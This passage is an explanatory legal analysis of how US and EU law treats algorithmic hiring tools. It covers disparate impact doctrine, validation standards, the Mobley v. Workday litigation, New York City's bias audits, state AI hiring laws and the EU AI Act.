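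A selection tool can meet the four-fifths rule and still be found to have a disparate impact. In Jones v. City of Boston (2014), a federal appeals court considered a hair drug test that more than 98% of Black police officers and more than 99% of white officers had passed, an impact ratio of about 0.99. Because the city had done thousands of tests, this difference was statistically significant, and the court held that this was enough to show disparate impact. A tool that screens millions of people could therefore fail this step because of a very small gap.

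The firm then has to prove that the tool is job-related. It has ratings for 400 dispatchers, and their scores on the tool correlate with the ratings at .20, about twice the minimum for statistical significance in a sample that size. If the judge accepts the ratings as a fair measure of the work, the firm has a good chance of passing this step.

The applicant can still win by showing that the firm refused a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose an expert refits the model without home addresses and gets the results in the second row of the table. The new version passes 16 more Black applicants and 16 fewer white ones, and 400 ratings are too few to reliably tell a correlation of .20 from one of .19. The firm would struggle to explain why it kept the old version. But the law is unclear about how close the alternative's validity has to be to the original's, and whether the firm must have known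 of the alternative before the suit. When the Boston case returned to the appeals court in 2016, the court let the officers argue that the police could have followed up positive hair tests with a series of urine tests.

An expert can refit a model under different rules in an afternoon, but can't rerun a year of interviews that way. Refitting requires the model and the applicants' data, which the applicant may not be able to get.

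### What counts as validation

The Uniform Guidelines describe how an employer can prove that a selection tool is related to the job. To establish criterion validity, the employer can correlate scores with production, errors, absence or length of service. It can use these measures without a full analysis of the job if it shows that they matter. Supervisors' ratings also qualify, but under the guidelines, employers should check them for bias, especially when ratings differ between groups.

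The correlation should normally be statistically significant at the 5% level, which is easy for a large employer to meet. With 10,000 employees, a correlation of .02 would pass, although choosing staff on such a score would be almost the same as choosing at random. The guidelines therefore call for closer review when a large study finds a low correlation and the tool has a large adverse impact.

Content validity suits tests that reproduce part of the job, such as asking Ellis and Morgan to reroute six lorries. An employer cannot use it to defend a test of a general trait like intelligence, personality or leadership, which rules it out for many game-based assessments. Construct validity could cover such traits, but it usually requires criterion evidence as well.

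An employer cannot rely on a vendor's reputation, sales literature or testimonials to show that a selection tool is valid. It can use another employer's validity study only if the two jobs involve much the same work. A firm that uses a language model to score CVs therefore has no automatic defence. Even if the model reliably finds the qualifications listed in an advertisement, the firm would still have to show that those qualifications matter for the job.

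### Why an employer cannot simply adjust the scores

In the 1980s the US Employment Service reported results on the General Aptitude Test Battery as percentiles within each racial group. If the average scores of Black and white applicants differed by 0.79 standard deviations, as they do on cognitive tests, a Black applicant with the average Black score would be at the 21st percentile among white applicants. The Service would report that applicant to employers as being at the 50th percentile.

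The 1991 Act banned employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of "employment related tests" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is unsettled whether a program's score for a CV counts as such a test, but even if it does not, treating applicants differently by race would usually be disparate treatment.

| Remedy for a racial gap | Does an applicant's result depend on race? | Likely legal position |
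|---|---|---|
| Bonus points or separate cut-offs | Yes | Forbidden |
| Shrinking noisy scores by a different amount for each race | Yes | Forbidden |
| Dropping or down-weighting features for everyone | No | Probably lawful before the tool is in use |
| Choosing weights that balance validity and the gap | No | Probably lawful before the tool is in use |
| Treating close scores as ties | No | Lawful if race does not break the ties |

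The ban therefore rules out shrinking scores differently by race, which would make predictions more accurate when one group's scores are noisier. It also rules out the separate cut-offs needed to meet Thorndike's definition of a fair test.

The majority in Ricci gives some support to vendors such as pymetrics, which use data on race only to choose a model's features. It said that employers may consider how to give every racial group a fair opportunity when designing a test. Pauline Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, argues that Ricci leaves employers free to revise a model for future applicants. New Haven's firefighters had already studied for and taken an exam when the city cancelled the results, but future applicants have no results to lose. An opponent could reply that choosing features for their racial effect is still a decision based on race. The Supreme Court has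 not ruled on a hiring model adjusted in this way.

### Age and disability

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over. In Smith v. City of Jackson (2005), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the ADEA but made them easier for employers to defend against. An employer needs only to have relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less discriminatory method exists. The Court found it reasonable that the city had given larger percentage raises to police officers with under five years' service, who were mostly younger, to match pay at nearby forces.

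Courts disagree about whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Title VII's disparate-impact clause mentions applicants, but the matching clause in the ADEA mentions only employees. In 2019 the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin held that the ADEA clause did not protect outside applicants, ruling against a 58-year-old lawyer who had applied for a job requiring three to seven years' experience.

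The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) is broader in that an employer must justify a test that tends to screen out even one person because of a disability, so an applicant does not need group statistics. Employers must also make reasonable accommodations, such as a different format for a timed game, and may not ask about disabilities before making a job offer. If Morgan's two-year gap was due to illness, asking about it could break this rule.

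The ban on adjusted scores does not mention age or disability. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the ADEA lets employers favour older workers over younger ones, and the ADA does not let people sue for being treated worse because they have no disability. Remedies that Title VII forbids for race can therefore be lawful for age or disability.

### When a biased label counts as job-related

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that the job-relatedness step offers little protection against models trained on biased records. The employer chooses an outcome it cares about, such as ratings or length of stay, and a program searches past records for anything that predicts it. The correlations it finds give the employer much of the proof it needs, even if prejudice shaped the records. Unless an applicant can show that the model's correlations are spurious,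 they write, "Title VII would appear to bless its use".

The problem may be even worse at the last step. In the earlier example of supervisors who underrated women, the biased model matched the ratings better than a model that predicted true output. An applicant who offered the accurate model as an alternative could lose, because it would look less valid when judged against the ratings, the only measure available.

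Albemarle partly helps applicants who challenge supervisors' ratings, because the Court refused to accept supervisors' rankings without knowing what they measured. But an applicant who says that ratings are biased needs evidence, and most employers have no objective record of output to compare with the ratings. It is harder to argue that length of stay is a vague measure, even though poor treatment at work can shorten it.

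In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Kim agrees that asking whether such a model is job-related is nearly circular. She relies instead on Title VII's ban on classifying people in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex, which she reads as covering models that worsen a group's disadvantage. She would make the employer prove that the model is statistically valid and free of bias from its data. This puts the burden on the party that chose the label and holds the records, but many employers could not prove that their supervisors' ratings are unbiased. Courts have so far kept to the usual three steps.

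Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, are more optimistic. A recruiter who rejects Morgan can offer a plausible reason afterwards, and may not know the real one. With a model, an investigator can see which outcome the developer chose to predict, which inputs the model used and how it was fitted. The investigator can also change one detail on a CV and score it again, or run the model on every past applicant. These checks would distinguish a gap between groups caused by the choice of outcome from one caused by the choice of inputs or by a difference that existed before anyone applied.

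They say this depends on developers keeping the records and courts being able to see them. Their argument is compatible with Barocas and Selbst's, because access to a model can make it easier to prove that the label caused a gap, but a judge may still decide that using the label was lawful.

### What the 2025 executive order changed

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The order required federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws that include such liability, including Title VII. It also required the attorney general and the chair of the EEOC to review pending cases that relied on disparate impact. The administration argues that this liability pushes employers towards hiring by race to avoid being sued.

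The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the EEOC would close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of the month. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, but those rules came from a different part of the Civil Rights Act.

A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. As of December 2026, Title VII still contains the disparate impact clause, Supreme Court precedents still bind the lower courts, and applicants can still sue. They must first file a complaint with the EEOC, but they can go to court after the agency closes it. If the EEOC rescinds the Uniform Guidelines, as it seems to have proposed, the four-fifths rule will lose its official source, but employers will still have to prove job-relatedness.

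The EEOC's withdrawal from disparate-impact cases still matters, because the agency can demand an employer's records before suing, while a rejected applicant often doesn't know that a program was involved. Employers also have a new reason to hesitate before narrowing a racial gap, since the EEOC still pursues disparate treatment, including of white applicants.

The main lawsuit over hiring software shows the change. Early in the case, the EEOC supported the applicant, Derek Mobley, citing its guidance on adverse impact and AI. The EEOC had deleted that guidance by May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

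### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring platform of Workday, a software company, and that every employer rejected him. His CV listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so it could reveal his race, sex and approximate age. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

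Workday replied that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. The discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday's tools. By contrast, she reasoned, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision.

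Lin was concerned about a gap in the law. She asked about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who did not know what the tool was doing could not be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be held liable as the employer's agent.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it. She let the disparate impact claims proceed. She compared Mobley's rejections to a single employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants who shared his traits.

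That comparison was enough when the judge had to accept his allegations as true, but it is weak statistical evidence. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday and more than 27 million offers in 2024. If each application had an independent 7.6% chance of an offer, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would be rejected every time. An applicant with a 2% chance each time would have a 13% chance of the same result. Employers who read the same CV may also reject it for the same reason, which need not be race or age.

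In the District Court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* of 16 May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, the result was not a recommendation, and either the employer received the result or Workday rejected them automatically.

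The standard at this stage is low, and meeting it only means that people receive a notice and can opt in. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform in the period. Lin answered that the number of people affected was no reason to withhold notice. She also reasoned that all the older applicants shared the question of whether the AI disadvantaged them, even if the effect varied between employers. Statistics across employers may be a poor way to settle that question, however, because pooling different positions can hide a gap between age groups or create one.

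In March 2026, Judge Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA, as HR Dive (2026) reports. Workday had argued that they cannot, citing decisions by two federal appeals courts and Congress's failure to pass an amendment covering applicants. Those appeals courts do not bind courts in California, and Lin found the EEOC's long-standing view that applicants are covered persuasive. An appeals court could still reverse this ruling, which would end the largest part of the case.

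Lin dismissed a disability claim because the complaint did not explain how software could detect the plaintiff's asthma or history of cancer. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, employment lawyer Heather Bussing doubted that it could. The plaintiffs then alleged that the tools used medical leave, interruptions in employment and patterns of treatment and recovery as proxies. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin allowed the revised claim to continue on 22 June. The plaintiffs have yet to offer proof that would answer Bussing's doubt. Lin also let people outside California sue under the state's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools there. She dismissed a new race claim by an Asian American plaintiff, who had not asked for permission to add it.

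The plaintiffs suing Workday have had difficulty getting evidence, which has tested Kleinberg and colleagues' hope that algorithms would make discrimination easier to prove. On 29 May 2026, another judge ruled that Workday could withhold the data from its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, add that the judge did not make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data either. Some employers had told the plaintiffs to get that data from Workday. The judge did order Workday to produce official reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools.

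The plaintiffs asked on 14 September for the case to become a class action. Unlike a collective, a class can include people who have not opted in. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. Workday argues that the case concerns three features that two companies built on different data, and that each customer can switch them on and configure them. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it.

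Workday adds that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes a rejection alone weaker evidence that a feature caused it. But most applications fail with or without the features, so the matching outcomes do not show that the features made no difference. Showing that would require comparing success rates by age among similar applicants with and without the features.

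In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue as a class over decisions made by individual managers. It said the case was different from one in which an employer gives everyone the same biased test. The plaintiffs suing Workday need its software to resemble such a test. Workday says that its tools are configured separately and that recruiters make the decisions, which would make the case look more like Dukes. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 to decide whether the claims can proceed together. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

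### The credit-reporting claim against Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, which sells candidate-ranking software, in a California court on 20 January 2026, using a claim that requires no proof of adverse impact. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they allege that the company compiles data from online sources, including social media, and sells rankings to large employers.

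Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a company that assembles or evaluates information about people and supplies reports on them to employers can be a consumer reporting agency. The employer must tell the applicant about the report and get permission, and must provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' argument that Eightfold's "Match Score" is such a report.

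If they are right, Morgan could see a low score before the haulage firm acted on it, and could dispute a false statement about the two-year gap. The law would help Morgan less if the facts were correct but the model gave the gap too much weight.

The case is now in federal court, and the latest reported step is Eightfold's April 2026 motion to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company says it only supplies software that analyses information people provide, for employers' internal use. Much therefore depends on where the data came from and who evaluated it. An employer that uses its own software to rank the CVs it received looks little like a credit bureau, but a vendor that adds information from elsewhere and sends back a score looks more like one.

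## What do the newer laws on hiring tools require?

Since 2021, New York City, several American states and the European Union have adopted rules that cover hiring tools. Most require employers to tell applicants about a tool, and some require a bias test or human review. None requires an employer to show, before using a tool, that its scores predict job performance.

| Law | Covers hiring tools from | Main demands | Test for group gaps? | Test for validity? |
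|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | May 2018 | Limits on fully automated decisions | No | No |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Yearly outside audit, published results, notice | Yes, for race and sex | No |
| California civil rights rules | October 2025 | Liability for discrimination, four years of records | If someone brings a claim | As a defence to a claim |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | January 2026 | Liability for discriminatory effects, notice | If someone brings a claim | Not mentioned |
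| Connecticut, SB 5 | October 2026, notices from October 2027 | Notice, no defence of blaming the software | No | No |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | No | No |
| EU AI Act | December 2027 | Risk controls, documentation, human oversight, notice | Developer must check its data for bias | Developer must declare accuracy |

### New York City's bias audits

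New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool and the characteristics it assesses. Applicants can't insist on a human assessment unless another law, such as one on disability, entitles them to it.

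The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that passes or fails applicants, the ratios compare selection rates. For a tool that gives scores, they compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so using the median can make a gap look smaller than it will be in practice.

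Suppose the haulage firm's tool scores equal numbers of white and Black applicants, and the groups' average scores differ by 0.23 standard deviations, which is the gap for structured interviews. The firm interviews the top-scoring tenth.

| Cut-off | White applicants above it | Black applicants above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, used in the audit | 54.6% | 45.4% | 0.83 |
| Top tenth, used by the firm | 12.0% | 8.0% | 0.67 |

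The published ratio would clear the four-fifths threshold, while the firm's actual selections would fall well short of it.

This law doesn't require employers to take any specific action after an audit, even if the result is bad, according to the city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023). Other discrimination laws still apply. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't measure validity.

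The guidance also lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling helps new users, which have no records, and small firms, which have too few for a meaningful ratio. But if the haulage firm adds 200 applicants to a pool of 100,000, its own hiring will barely affect the result. Pooling different positions can also hide gaps, as the pymetrics records showed.

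If there are still too few records, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits from 44 published reports. It found that 16% of the audits used test data, and some of those relied on randomly generated scores.

Missing information was more common. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the city forbids auditors to guess it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter:

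lowest possible selection rate = selected / (known + unknown)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown) / (known + unknown).

If a tool passes half of white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, the reported ratio of Black to white pass rates is 0.90. If another 50 applicants of unknown race were all Black, the true ratio could be from 0.60 to 1.27, depending on how many of them passed. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed enough information could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest.

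### Employers who decide the law doesn't apply

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The haulage firm would need an audit if it gave the tool's score slightly more weight than a recruiter's rating, but not if it weighted the two equally. Employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, and each judges for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool.

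For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers could not tell whether employers without a report used no such tool, had decided the law did not cover them, or were breaking it. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may differ for other kinds of employer.

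Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The largest fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue for more than that. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The auditors also thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8.

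Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the finding of Wright and colleagues, who counted individual ratios. Their 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each, so a few low ratios spread across the reports can leave half of them with at least one. Some low ratios will also be due to chance in small groups, although auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

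The state comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the office's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible department. The department had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so the check could not have caught employers that had not published one.

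The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to look for violations beyond the complaints it receives. (Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells these audits.) That refusal leaves the main weakness in place, because applicants can hardly complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

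Employers and civil-rights advocates pressed for opposing changes to the law while the city was writing the rules. One public commenter asked the city to remove "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the definition of a covered tool. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, cite research that found industry lobbying helped narrow the definition and keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audits.

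### California and Illinois: liability for the result

California's rules apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated tools and don't require a published audit. Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025) notes that the rules cover both direct discrimination and disparate impact. An employer whose tool has an adverse impact can defend it as job-related, so the tool's validity can matter, but only after someone has brought a claim. Employers must keep the tool's data for four years, which applicants' lawyers can then examine.

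The rules make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. This gives employers a strong reason to test but doesn't require them to. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, lawyers who represent employers, therefore overstate the rules when they describe them as requiring testing. They consider the final version less burdensome than the first draft.

Illinois took a similar approach in HB 3773, which makes it a civil rights violation to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" (AGORA, *Illinois Public Act 103-0804*, 2024). The act also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes, though zip codes are only one of the many group proxies in an application.

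The act applies to recruitment and hiring, but it protects "employees" and requires notice to "an employee". Its definition of that word mentions applicants for apprenticeships but not applicants for ordinary jobs. Lawyers generally read the act as covering all applicants, which fits its purpose, but an employer could argue that ordinary applicants are not covered. The same kind of argument has divided courts in age discrimination cases.

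It is also unclear what the notice must contain. In May 2026, Illinois proposed rules that would have required employers to name the product and its vendor, the data it collects and the decisions it influences. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that the state withdrew them on 2 June to consult other agencies. The draft covered any AI that "influences or facilitates" a decision, so employers could not have avoided the rules by giving the score slightly less weight, as they can in New York. The duty to give notice remains in force.

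### Colorado and Connecticut: notice and a second look

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have gone further than any other state law. It required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it also required employers to assess their tools' impact. The state postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May, before it took effect. Technology companies had objected to its costs, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports concerns that it would drive them out of the state.

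The replacement law, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), drops the general duty of care. From 1 January 2027, an employer must tell applicants when a tool will materially influence a decision. If the employer rejects an applicant, it must explain the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. Applicants can correct false data and ask for "meaningful human review". Developers must tell employers about the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations.

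Under this law, Morgan could find out that a tool had influenced the haulage firm's rejection, and could correct the error if a CV parser had recorded a two-year gap as five years. If the gap was recorded correctly but given too much weight, Morgan would have to rely on the human reviewer. Because applicants exercise these rights individually, the rights are poorly suited to finding a disparity between groups. The state attorney general enforces the act and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the act also voids contract terms that would make an employer or vendor pay for the other's discriminatory use of a tool.

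Connecticut's SB 5 also relies on disclosure. Since 1 October 2026, an employer has been unable to defend itself against a discrimination claim by citing its use of an automated tool. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. The provision probably changes less than that description suggests, since an employer's motives were already irrelevant to a disparate impact claim. The state's civil rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account, but testing does not guarantee protection.

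The act's notice requirements apply to systems deployed from October 2027. According to Mondaq, only the attorney general can enforce them, and the act requires no risk assessment. Employers can therefore comply without learning whether their tool treats groups differently.

### Federal attempts to stop state laws

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he singled out Colorado's original act, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the suit could also delay the law that replaced the act.

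Only Congress or a court can override a state law, and Mills reported in late November 2026 that there was still no federal law on AI in hiring. But federal policy can weaken local audits in other ways. Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from a workforce report that large employers file with the EEOC, and the commission has proposed abolishing it. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Coalition Opposing Trump Administration’s Proposal* (2026) describes objections from 22 attorneys general, who argue that abolishing the report would probably increase discrimination.

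### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software as high-risk if it targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. The reasons given in its preamble are that these systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. A tool that does only a narrow clerical task can be exempt, but not if it profiles people, so CV-ranking software is covered.

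Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the vendor. It must manage risks, examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical documentation and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. It must also declare how accurate the tool is. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a validity study, but the Act does not specify what hiring software should predict accurately, so a vendor could report how well its scores match past recruiters' decisions.

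Under the EU AI Act, the employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is being used. Rejected applicants can ask for an explanation of the tool's role. The Act sets no impact ratio. Vendors of hiring tools generally certify their own compliance, whereas New York requires an outside auditor.

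These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards for vendors were not ready, and in 2026 the EU's lawmakers moved the date to 2 December 2027. Industry groups had asked for more time, while civil-society groups opposed the delay, saying it weakened people's protections. Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer emotions from a candidate's face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons.

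### The GDPR and fully automated rejection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts hiring without human involvement. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly, and the preamble gives online recruitment as an example. The exceptions are decisions made with the person's explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract and decisions authorised by law. In the first two cases, the applicant can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

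The GDPR also restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health, which makes it harder for employers to check whether their tools' results differ between groups. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and with safeguards.

Vendors can't always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to their client. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose score effectively decides who gets an interview. The decision is not solely automated if a recruiter at the haulage firm reads Morgan's file and is free to change the result, but it would be if the recruiter approved a list of rejections without reading it. For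 cases in between, the law has no simple test of how independent a reviewer must be, and in the experiment with biased recommendations, people who were free to disagree mostly followed the model.
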